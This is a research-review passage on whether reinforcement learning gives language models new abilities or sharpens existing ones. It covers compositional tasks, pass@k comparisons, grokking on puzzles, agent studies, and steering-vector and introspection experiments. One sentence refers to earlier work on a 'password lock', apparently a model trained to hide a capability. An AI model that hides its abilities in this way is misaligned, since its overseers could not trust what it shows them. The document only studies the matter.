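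For example, suppose that multiplying an unknown number by 4 and adding 3 gives 1, modulo 11. Backward reasoning undoes one step at a time. Subtracting 3 from 1 gives −2, which is 9 modulo 11. Multiplying by 3 undoes multiplying by 4, because 4 × 3 is 12, which is 1 modulo 11. So the answer is 9 × 3 = 27, which is 5 modulo 11. Forward reasoning carries the unknown through the steps, writes 4*x* + 3 = 1 and solves the equation at the end. With nine steps, forward reasoning has to keep a long expression correct, whereas backward reasoning only has to handle a number at each step. Forward reasoning is easier for problems that ask for the result.

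Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 worked solutions to problems of two to five steps. One copy was trained only on forward solutions, one only on backward solutions, and one on a random mixture. Afterwards, all three scored about 80% on problems of that length. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the copies on problems of six to nine steps. The table gives first-try accuracy on these harder problems before and after reinforcement learning.

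| Strategies in the worked solutions | Find the result | Find the starting number | All problems, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% | 50.8% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both strategies had been choosing between them at random. Within about 40 training steps, it learned to use forward reasoning for one type of problem and backward reasoning for the other. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection. Strategy improvement, in which the model gets better at a method it already uses, was slower and is easiest to see in the backward-only model's rise from 38.9% to 96.0%.

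The single-strategy models also needed harder problems to improve. When the reinforcement learning used only problems of two to five steps, both got somewhat worse at longer ones. The mixed model's score still rose from 47% to 60%, mostly because it got better at choosing its strategy.

Training can make a model use an existing method more often, which can look as if training had created the method. When 90% of the training problems required finding the result, the mixed model's share of forward solutions also rose to about 90%. Someone who counted only forward solutions would see a large change in behaviour, even though the model could already use the method.

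The single-strategy models never learned the method they lacked, even though the forward-only model already had the parts of backward reasoning. Its solutions to equations ended by subtracting a number and undoing a multiplication, and backward reasoning repeats those operations. Training also had correct answers to reward, since at 11% accuracy more than half of all groups of eight answers contain one. But 11% is close to what guessing among eleven symbols would give, so the correct answers were probably luck and reinforcing them taught the model nothing useful.

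Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested composition directly, with problems in which the answer to one part becomes a number in the next. When the worked solutions included some two-part problems, reinforcement learning greatly improved the model on problems with three to five parts. When the solutions included no two-part problems, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could do each part alone. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's ability to compose but does not teach it from scratch, and they note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

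### Two measurements instead of one

Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on how well the starting model performs each component skill when prompted for it alone, and on whether complete solutions lie within the model's effective support.

| | Complete solutions turn up | Complete solutions don't turn up |
|---|---|---|
| **All component skills work** | Amplification: training makes existing successes reliable | Composition-limited: the model has the parts but can't assemble them |
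| **A component skill fails** | Probably a faulty test, or a model that guesses or uses another method | Acquisition-limited: the model first has to learn the missing skill |

Qu's test case used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 58214 into 82145 and then 12145. Only Gemma-3-1B learned to chain these operations in the experiment described earlier.

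Qu gave other copies of the three models 100 or 300 worked examples of chains before the reinforcement learning. The table shows first-try accuracy before and after reinforcement learning. The "after" figures are averages over three runs.

| Model | No example chains | 100 example chains | 300 example chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
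| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

All these models performed the single operations almost perfectly, so mastery of the parts can't explain the differences. Training changed how often they produced complete solutions. A hundred examples raised the rate to about 5% in the two Qwen models, and reinforcement learning then increased it about sevenfold. Gemma's improvement came almost entirely from the examples, 300 of which raised its rate from 0% to 96% before any reinforcement learning.

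Testing each skill separately can miss one that a model has. Some models learned only the rotation as a separate skill and met the addition only inside the 300 example chains. When asked to do the addition alone, they got it right at most 1% of the time. Yet reinforcement learning raised the share of chains they solved from between 0.1% and 0.5% to between 17% and 40%, so they could evidently do the addition as part of a chain.

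Qu concedes that the experiments don't show that testing the parts predicts anything beyond what the success rate on whole problems already predicts. Qu also proposes giving a model the first few steps of a correct solution to see whether it can finish. A large improvement would suggest that the model has trouble assembling the steps, but it could also occur because the model has fewer steps left to complete.

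### Practising the parts or practising the whole

In the experiments with string functions, reinforcement learning on single functions did little to improve performance on chains of functions. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) found much the same in mathematics in *OMEGA*. For each pair of skills, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems that used the skills separately, then tested it on problems that needed both. For example, the training problems might involve finding common factors of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials, and the test problems finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. The model improved a lot on the separate skills, but the gains seldom carried over to the combined problems.

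*OMEGA* never rewarded a combined solution in training, though it is often contrasted with the more optimistic studies. Its results agree with what Yuan and colleagues found when they trained on single functions, but provide little evidence about what happens when training does reward combinations.

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained instruction-tuned models to update data structures such as lists and search trees, using either single updates or sequences of updates. Models trained on single updates barely improved on sequences. Those trained on sequences did improve on them, and generally kept or improved their accuracy on single updates.

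Part of their explanation is that errors accumulate from step to step. Chains also produce intermediate results that are rare in single-step practice, and the model may be less accurate on these. For example, after func_15, the next string function receives a string full of « and » marks. When a task splits into branches and later merges the results, even perfect accuracy on single steps doesn't guarantee that a model can do the merging. On such a task, the models trained on single steps were nearly perfect at those steps, but their accuracy on the whole task fell to almost zero as the problems grew.

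The coding experiments in *RL Grokking Recipe* are at least one exception. Sun and colleagues tested a trained model on unseen combinations of features in simulation programs, such as a box that both rotates and moves, and success rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. They suggest that a programmer can combine such features by merging two pieces of code, whereas the combined problems in *OMEGA* require a new line of reasoning. Success on problems that needed a qualitatively different solution stayed near zero here too.

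Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, asked which kind of supervised training better prepares a model for reinforcement learning on whole problems. They invented biographies and trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B to answer questions about them using two skills, recalling facts from memory and reading new facts in the prompt. A question that combines both might name a magazine's new editor in the prompt and ask for the occupation of the editor's business partner. The model has to remember who the partner is and what that person does.

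A model trained on the two skills separately answered 24% to 35% of combined questions, depending on how unfamiliar they were. A model trained directly on combined questions answered 90% of the familiar kind but only 18% of those involving a relation it had never been asked about. Both models then went through the same reinforcement learning on combined questions.

The model trained on the parts kept its gain from reinforcement learning even with 512 tries per question, but for the model trained on the whole, the version without reinforcement learning caught up by about 32 tries. Models trained on only one of the two skills gained much less than the one trained on both. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning builds new skills only in a model that has first mastered the parts.

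However, the starting model was already right 24% to 35% of the time, so complete solutions were common before the first reward. Given the gap at 512 tries, its successes must have been unevenly spread, with many questions it answered easily and others it almost never got right. Reinforcement learning could have strengthened the method on the easy questions and carried it over to the rest. The model trained on the whole task also had little room to improve on familiar questions, though that doesn't explain its weak gains on unfamiliar ones.

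### What could explain the disagreement

The starting success rate explains most of these results. Yuan and colleagues' model, Cheng and colleagues' model and the Gemma model that improved without example chains all sometimes solved the chains they trained on. In Qu's experiments, the models whose complete solutions never appeared gained nothing. Krishnamurthy and colleagues don't report how often their model, when it had seen no composed examples, solved multi-part problems before reinforcement learning. We therefore can't be sure that it belongs in that group, but their design makes a very low rate likely.

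One reason is that the two studies began training at different depths. Yuan and colleagues rewarded chains of two parts, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with three to five. If a model makes each link between parts correctly one time in 10, and makes no other mistakes, it solves one two-part problem in 10 but only one five-part problem in 10,000. The supervised training may have lowered the rate further, because it trained a small model repeatedly on solutions in one rigid format that all stopped after a single answer.

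Guessing probably made things worse. With eleven possible answers, a model that can't chain the parts still earns a reward by guessing about once in eleven tries, and these rewards could easily outnumber those from rare real successes. A string is much harder to guess, and Qu's checker required every intermediate step to be right.

Depth alone is a poor measure of difficulty, however. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracked the expressions that models wrote for Countdown during reinforcement learning. The models mastered balanced expressions such as (*a* + *b*) × (*c* − *d*) before deeply nested ones. Among expressions of the same depth, they had lasting trouble with those nested on the right, such as *a* − (*b* × (*c* + *d*)). Two studies that both report "three steps" may therefore have set tasks of quite different difficulty.

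Training length explains less. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for 500 to 1,000 steps and Yuan and colleagues for about 600, although the number of answers per step can vary. Qu used only 150 steps, so the two Qwen models might have found a complete solution in a longer run. Model size alone doesn't explain the results either, because Gemma, with about a billion parameters, succeeded where a larger Qwen model failed.

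Several of these experiments show that rewarding short combinations can produce longer ones that were almost absent before, much as Zhang and colleagues found with longer arithmetic stories. None shows reinforcement learning assembling a whole from its parts when the model could not reach a complete solution to any training problem. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar effect on longer combinations in models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. Training on pairs of linked problems raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three to 69%, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original, unlinked problems. The 40% score means, though, that the model could already solve many such chains without training on linked problems.

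Two changes to the existing experiments would test this explanation. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model without composed examples could start reinforcement learning on two-part problems whose answers are too long to guess, and Yuan and colleagues' model could start on chains of six instead of two. If the starting success rate is what matters, the first model should learn to compose and the second should learn little or nothing.

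## Sampling language models before and after reinforcement learning

Most of the argument over whether reinforcement learning creates abilities rests on one test. Researchers let a model try each problem many times, before and after training, and plot pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in *k* tries, against *k*. If training only raises the probability of answers the model could already produce, the original model should catch up as *k* grows. If training adds new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead however many tries both get.

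Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems one time in 20. After reinforcement learning, it solves 60 of them nine times in ten and never solves the other 40. With one try per problem, its score rises from 5% to 54%. With 128 tries, the original model solves nearly all 100 problems, while the trained model solves only 60. The two models score about the same with 18 tries.

### Where the curves cross

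Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in almost every case they tested. For mathematics, they used pre-trained Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. Other developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to these models, rewarding only correct final answers. Yue and colleagues compared each model before and after this training on six sets of problems, from school arithmetic to the American competition AIME, with 128 tries per problem on the easier sets and 1,024 on the hardest.

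With one try per problem, the models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the base models. The base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of tries, and then solved more. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 tries. The base models had no worked examples in the prompt, and they often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers. Results were similar for programming problems and mathematics with diagrams, but those comparisons usually started with models that had already been trained to follow instructions.

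Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others as training went on.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

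Most of the loss on new problems came late in training. With 128 problems in each step, the model had practised each training problem about 29 times by step 450. Its first-try score was still rising quickly on those problems but had almost levelled off on new ones. Some of the loss may come from training on a small set of problems for too long. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on the same data, three matched or slightly beat the model from before reinforcement learning when given 256 tries at each new problem.

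### Whether the trained answers were there before

A pass@k curve averages over problems, so a trained model can score lower overall even if it solves some problems that the untrained model missed. Yue and colleagues therefore listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one stretch of about 50 programming problems, the instruction-tuned starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

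They also asked how likely the trained model's answers had been before training. For this they used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)^{-1/T}$$

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a perplexity of 1 would mean the model was certain of every token. Yue and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of two AIME problems from both the base model and the version trained with reinforcement learning. The base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same perplexity as its own most likely answers. They concluded that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning.

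Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is an average over tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token answer depends on one token that the untrained model would choose one time in a million. That token raises the perplexity of the whole answer by only 1.4%. The check can show that trained answers look familiar to the untrained model, but it can't rule out that an answer depends on a choice the untrained model would rarely make. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning's contribution in its subtitle as "a few decisions the base model would not make".

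Sampling is more direct evidence, and for easy problems it supports Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, always choosing its most likely next token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. With 64 random samples per problem, the model solved all 29 even before reinforcement learning. Its success rate on a single random sample was already 23.5%, so it had seemed unable to solve them mostly because only one answer per problem was checked.

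Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, sorted questions by how often two small pre-trained Qwen models got them right in 256 tries. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised the success rate by 36.6 points on training questions the model had solved 65 to 128 times, but by only about half a point on those it had solved four times or fewer. They think the easier questions have more influence on training, because a group of answers that all fail has none, and that performance on the hardest questions suffers as a result.

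The evidence for actual harm is weaker. On the test set, about a sixth of the questions that the untrained model had solved one to four times went unsolved after training. But a question with a true success rate of one in 256 has a 37% chance of going unsolved in the next 256 tries even if the model doesn't change. For an even mix of questions with rates of one, two, three and four in 256, the figure is about 14%, so chance alone could explain most of the loss.

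Another of their experiments is evidence against pure sharpening. They fine-tuned the original 1.5-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers, and its test accuracy went from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they used correct answers from the reinforcement-trained version instead, accuracy reached 74.2%, close to that version's own 74.8%, so its correct answers were evidently better training material. Kim and colleagues go too far in inferring that such answers were absent before reinforcement learning. They used at most eight of the original model's correct answers per question, so better ones may have existed but been rare.

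### What a stronger teacher adds

Yue and colleagues also tested a model that DeepSeek had made by distillation, which here meant fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions from its stronger reasoning model, R1. The distilled model scored clearly higher than the pre-trained one at every value of *k*. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, could not.

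DeepSeek had used about 800,000 solutions, which could teach new mathematical knowledge as well as a style of reasoning. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues distilled their own model using only questions that the pre-trained model could already answer correctly at least sometimes. Its first-try accuracy rose, but it could solve hardly any more problems when given many tries, and it did worse on the hardest ones, much as models do after reinforcement learning. They attribute DeepSeek's model being able to solve a wider range of problems to the knowledge in the solutions.

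A small amount of outside help may be enough if it is given on the right problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used large samples to find problems at the edge of what a model could solve. It gave the model a teacher's guidance on a few of these problems, then continued training it with rewards. This improved pass@256 more consistently than rewards alone. But the teacher's guidance was new information, so the result doesn't show that rewards alone would have been enough.

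### From no solutions to nearly all of them

Sun and colleagues looked for a case in which the model had no visible successes before reinforcement learning. They built a collection of programming problems called DELTA, part of which comes from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape each robot carries. One kind of machine removes a colour from the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that colour, and another adds a colour to the end. Solutions to the original game survived only as images, and the researchers invented new puzzles and a new text language for the factories, so no model could have seen the solutions in pre-training.

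In HAS, the puzzle family they studied most closely, the model must design a factory that accepts every robot whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. They used 742 of these puzzles for training and 100 for testing. Their starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 tries at each.

Training that rewarded only complete solutions failed. Each hundred steps sampled 76,800 answers, so this failure is better evidence than the original test that complete solutions were extremely rare. Sun and colleagues then gave credit for each test that a program passed. The partial score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, but fewer than one answer in 10,000 was a complete solution. Starting from the resulting model, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply,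 and the final model solved nearly every puzzle.

Sun and colleagues call this grokking, a term for sudden success after a long period without visible progress. That period included about 346,000 sampled answers, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 35 complete solutions. A hundredfold improvement from 0.01% to 1% would look flat on an ordinary graph. According to *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a model picks up a new action once training has included enough groups of attempts in which that action won, and researchers can calculate in advance how many groups are needed. If successes accumulate slowly at first, one would expect a long wait followed by a quick rise.

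The jump doesn't prove that the ability was new either. Sun and colleagues saw a similar jump when they trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, even though it could solve some of the basic cases before training.

A model can earn partial credit without understanding how to find a pattern. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes every test in which the tape lacks the pattern. Partial credit can guide training only if some answers score higher than others, so the model must already have written programs that passed different numbers of tests, but those differences don't establish that it had a trace of the skill.

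In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues tried a curriculum instead of partial credit. The model practised basic puzzles and then one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. One involved recognising repeated patterns, and the other involved treating colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. The model went on to master HAS after the pattern puzzles but not after the number puzzles. The untrained model could occasionally solve the pattern puzzles, so training seems to have built on that related skill, even though the model had never been seen to produce a complete HAS solution.

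On a harder family, PREPEND, partial credit raised the partial score a little, but the model never produced a complete solution. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was also already instruction-tuned, and its pre-trained version might have started closer to a solution or further away. Sun and colleagues saw the same sudden rise on HAS with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model, so the effect probably isn't peculiar to one small Qwen model.

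### Longer training and earlier starting points

Another response to Yue and colleagues was that the models they tested had not trained for long enough. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on a wide range of tasks. They also periodically replaced the reference model in the divergence penalty with a newer version, so the penalty no longer held the model close to its starting point. Sun and colleagues cite *ProRL*'s gains on letter-grid puzzles, which the starting model did badly on. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that the model's abilities expanded lastingly on some hard programming problems and unfamiliar tasks but plateaued on others. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so *ProRL* is evidence about what long training can add to a distilled model.

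*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) avoids this complication by starting from a purely pre-trained model in a controlled setting. The pre-trained model solved no problems at the three hardest of five difficulty levels in 64 tries, and even with 1,024 tries it almost never found complete solutions to the hard problems. After reinforcement learning, the model solved them reliably within 16 tries. This is the reverse of the pattern in ordinary mathematics, and it holds up to 1,024 tries, the same number Yue and colleagues used on AIME.

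Bansal and colleagues think the order of training matters. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to pre-training checkpoints of their billion-parameter model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on school mathematics. In the usual order, they first fine-tuned a checkpoint on one worked solution per question. This raised pass@32 considerably, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that sharpening is a side effect of the supervised stage, in which the model has already seen solutions to the same questions.

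This can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics models in Yue and colleagues' study had also gone straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The undisclosed synthetic mathematics in Qwen's pre-training data may have had much the same effect as a supervised stage. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 tries, and many of Yue and colleagues' curves crossed only after more tries than that. With more tries, Bansal and colleagues' checkpoints from before reinforcement learning might have caught up too.

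They also found that with about 23 worked solutions per question instead of one, supervised fine-tuning alone did better than reinforcement learning at 8 and 32 tries. This fits what Yue and colleagues found about distillation. Seeing many different solutions seems to have widened the range of questions the model could answer more than reinforcement learning did.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a contrary result. Verma trained Qwen3-14B, which already had a reasoning mode, for 200 steps and tested it on 30 mathematics problems. First-try accuracy rose by about two percentage points, but the share of problems solved within 64 tries fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the starting model had failed. Verma concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens a model's existing abilities but does not expand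 them, and cancelled a longer run for that reason.

The fall from 66.7% to 63.3% is a difference of one problem, from 20 to 19, so it is very weak evidence that the model lost anything. The ten unsolved problems are somewhat better evidence that it gained nothing. Verma grants that the sample is small and that the recipe in *ProRL* has not been tested in this set-up.

Verma also measured which tokens the training had affected. Half of the total change in probability fell on 5% of the tokens, and the largest changes came where the starting model's predictions had been least certain. That fits the idea that training improves selection among continuations the starting model could already produce. But the measurement used text written by the starting model, so it couldn't include steps that only the trained model would produce.

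### Agents that work in many steps

Reinforcement learning may have different effects when the model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps. Zhai and colleagues proposed a measure called PASS@(*k*,*T*), the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most *T* rounds of tool use. Varying *T* shows whether a problem needs more rounds of tool use or just more attempts.

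On the questions that need two searches in sequence, the two models' curves cross in the opposite direction from those of Yue and colleagues. With one attempt, the instruction-tuned starting model was slightly ahead, at 36.3% to 33.5%. The trained model moved ahead at about four attempts. Its lead was largest at 64, but the final gap of four questions out of 100 is small enough to be chance. On mathematics problems, which the training did not include, both versions solved 84 out of 100, but each solved three that the other missed, so even unrelated training can change the results on a few problems.

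The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is clearer. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned another copy on expert demonstrations for the same 200 training questions. The model trained with rewards solved nine two-search questions that this copy missed, and missed only one that the copy solved. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Neither the starting model nor the reward-trained one gained much from more than two rounds of search, so training with rewards had made the model better at turning the same number of searches into correct answers rather than teaching it longer chains of searches.

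The gap is much larger in *KARL* (2026), a study by Databricks AI Research. The researchers trained GLM 4.5 Air, a model that could already work as a search agent, to write reports from biomedical papers. They scored each report by how many of the expected facts it contained and kept the best score out of *k* attempts. After three rounds of training, a single attempt scored as well on average as the starting model's best of eight, and the trained model's best of two beat the starting model's best of sixteen.

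These scores are averages across reports, so a moderate improvement in every report could have raised them without the model solving any question that had been beyond it. A second test in *KARL* used questions with a single right answer. Of the questions that the starting model had failed in all 16 tries, the trained model solved 37.2% at least once in 16 tries. The researchers had left those questions out of training, so the model hadn't memorised the answers. But a model that solves a question 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing it 16 times in a row, and a 56% chance of solving it at least once in the next 16 tries. The starting model would therefore have solved some of these questions in a second run, and without knowing how many, one can't say how much of the 37.2% is due to training.

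*KARL* also suggests one reason agents improve. During a long search, the model has to summarise its earlier steps to make room for new ones. On the single-answer questions, the untrained model scored 44%. The score rose to 54% when the trained model wrote the summaries and the untrained model did everything else. It was 57% when the trained model did both, so better summaries account for most of the gain.

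Small improvements of this kind compound over a long task. If a task takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole task about once in 70,000 tries. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. Training that only made each step more reliable would look like a new ability in any feasible test of the whole task. This may be why the pessimistic results come mostly from single-answer mathematics and the optimistic ones from agents and long programs.

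Agents don't always gain from training, however. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), the share of command-line tasks that one model solved within eight tries fell from 46.1% to 39.3% over 20 training steps. The difference is six tasks out of 89, and the run was too short to measure what training could have added.

### Guesses, small samples and lost variety

Lucky guesses become a serious problem at large *k*. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 tries. Guessing can also favour the base model, because a model that spreads its answers widely hits the right one by accident more often than a model that keeps repeating the same mistake.

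Yue and colleagues checked in several ways whether lucky guesses explained the result. They had the 7-billion-parameter model answer the AIME problems without any reasoning, removed those it got right only occasionally, and found the same pattern on the remaining 18. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems that each version had solved. On school mathematics, they found valid reasoning for 24 of the untrained model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On the filtered AIME problems, they found it for five of the six they could judge for the untrained model and four of six for the trained one. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where solutions must pass a set of tests and are very hard to guess. Guessing inflates the scores at large *k*, but it doesn't explain the main result.

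Many studies also treat the problems a model solves within a fairly small number of tries, *k*, as the limit of what it can do. The table shows the 95% upper confidence bound on the model's success rate on a single problem when every try has failed.

| Starting model and task | Largest *k* | Success rate still possible after *k* failures |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air, search | 16 | 17% |
| Billion-parameter pre-training checkpoints, school mathematics | 32 | 8.9% |
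| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, search | 64 | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 64 | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, factory puzzles | 128 | 2.3% |
| Small pre-trained Qwen models, mathematics | 256 | 1.2% |
| Pre-trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models, AIME | 1,024 | 0.3% |

*KARL* has the smallest sample and reports some of the most striking gains. Researchers could improve on this with little extra compute by sampling the starting model many more times on just the problems that only the trained model solved. Only five of Zhai and colleagues' two-search questions are in this group.

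A model can score lower at large *k* without having lost an ability, because training makes its answers more alike and extra tries then add less. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its answers were as varied, token by token, as the untrained model's. Its score at large *k* improved slightly but stayed below the untrained model's, so reduced variety explains only part of the gap. A training penalty for moving away from the starting model, which might be expected to preserve variety, left first-try accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@128 a little, but the untrained model still eventually overtook the trained one.

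Not every kind of reinforcement learning reduces variety. Zhai and colleagues counted the different search sequences each model produced in 64 attempts at each question that needed two searches. The starting model averaged 40, the model trained with reinforcement learning 46, and the model fine-tuned on expert demonstrations 15. The fine-tuned model also solved the fewest of these questions.

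## Looking inside the model: backtracking and reports of internal states

Sampling shows only what a model writes. Even if a behaviour never appears in samples, the pre-trained model may already perform some of the computations it requires, and researchers can look for these inside the model. They may find that the model computes what the behaviour needs but does not use it in its output, or that a necessary part is missing.

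As a language model processes text, each layer turns every token into a list of thousands of numbers, called the token's activations. A concept or behaviour often corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. Researchers find this direction by comparing average activations with and without the concept, much as Le and colleagues did for the password lock. They can then add the direction, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs. Adding one for "bread", for example, makes the model more likely to write about bread.

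Finding a direction shows that the model's activations differ between two kinds of text. Steering tests whether that difference affects what the rest of the model computes.

### A signal that only the reasoning model acts on

Gandhi and colleagues found that backtracking helps a model improve during reinforcement learning. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of backtracking inside the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B and inside DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning that base model on solutions from its reasoning model R1.

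They had the distilled model answer 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to mark the sentences where the distilled model backtracked. They then ran the same text through the base model and computed a direction from its activations shortly before those sentences. The best position was about 8 to 13 tokens before a marked sentence, usually near the start of the previous one.

Adding this direction to the distilled model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Adding the same direction to the base model's activations did not make it backtrack, and neither did adding one computed from the distilled model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Two random directions in a space this large would usually have a similarity within 0.03 of zero.

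The base model's direction did not simply make the word "wait" more likely, since it did not favour "wait" or "but" when Ward and colleagues translated it into scores for output tokens. Directions computed from other parts of the reasoning, such as deductions, had much less effect on backtracking than this one.

In a forum post about the work, Ward and colleagues conclude that backtracking "isn't a totally new behavior learned during finetuning". In their view, the base model already represented something that tends to come before backtracking, and fine-tuning taught the model to backtrack in response. They tested whether this was uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive.

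The evidence suggests that fine-tuning reused an existing signal, but it is limited. The base model was given text written by the distilled model, so it may have detected a cue in the text without being able to produce such reasoning itself. Fine-tuning also started from the base model's weights, so many directions are probably similar in both models. Comparing the two models' directions for unrelated features of the text would show whether a similarity of 0.74 is unusually high.

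The direction is also only part of the mechanism. It is present in much of the distilled model's text, often without leading to backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. The study covers a single pair of models. The R1 solutions used for fine-tuning also contained plenty of backtracking, so the experiment suggests how the model learned from those examples but can't show that backtracking would have appeared without them.

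Adding random noise to the distilled model's activations also made it write "wait" somewhat more often. The model seems to respond to some disturbances in its processing, which raises the question of whether a model can report such a disturbance when asked.

### Asking a model about an injected thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added a steering vector for a word such as "dust" or "poetry" to the activations.

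At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because a model that had already written about the concept could infer the injection from its own text.

None of the pre-trained models that Lindsey tested could detect injected concepts. They often reported injections when there were none, so their correct reports were not evidence that they had detected anything. The behaviour appeared only after later training, although few people would have thought to train for it.

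Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the training stage that produces introspective awareness. The pre-trained Gemma3-27B claimed to detect an injection on 42.3% of trials without one and on 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with one, depending on the strength. The instruction-tuned version detected about 39% of injections at the strength they mostly used, with no false positives. It therefore said "yes" after an injection about as often as the pre-trained model, but no longer did so without an injection.

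OLMo-3.1-32B allows a closer comparison because its developers released a version from each stage of training. Macar and colleagues tested these versions and also did short training runs of their own, mostly starting from the supervised fine-tuned version. The score in the table is the rate of claimed detections with an injection minus the rate without one.

| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | Difference in percentage points |
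|---|---|
| Released version after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Released version after DPO | +9.8 |
| Macar and colleagues' own DPO run | +14.4 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers only | −13.5 |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |

Correct discrimination appeared only after preference training. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the same pairs didn't produce it, so the contrast between better and worse answers seems to matter.

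No single subject in the preference data was necessary for the behaviour. When Macar and colleagues removed one subject at a time, the difference stayed between 8.3 and 14.2 points. When they trained on only one subject, it was between 3.8 and 14.9 points. The behaviour therefore can't have come from a small set of examples about injected thoughts. Fine-tuning seems to have produced a behaviour that its data did not demonstrate.

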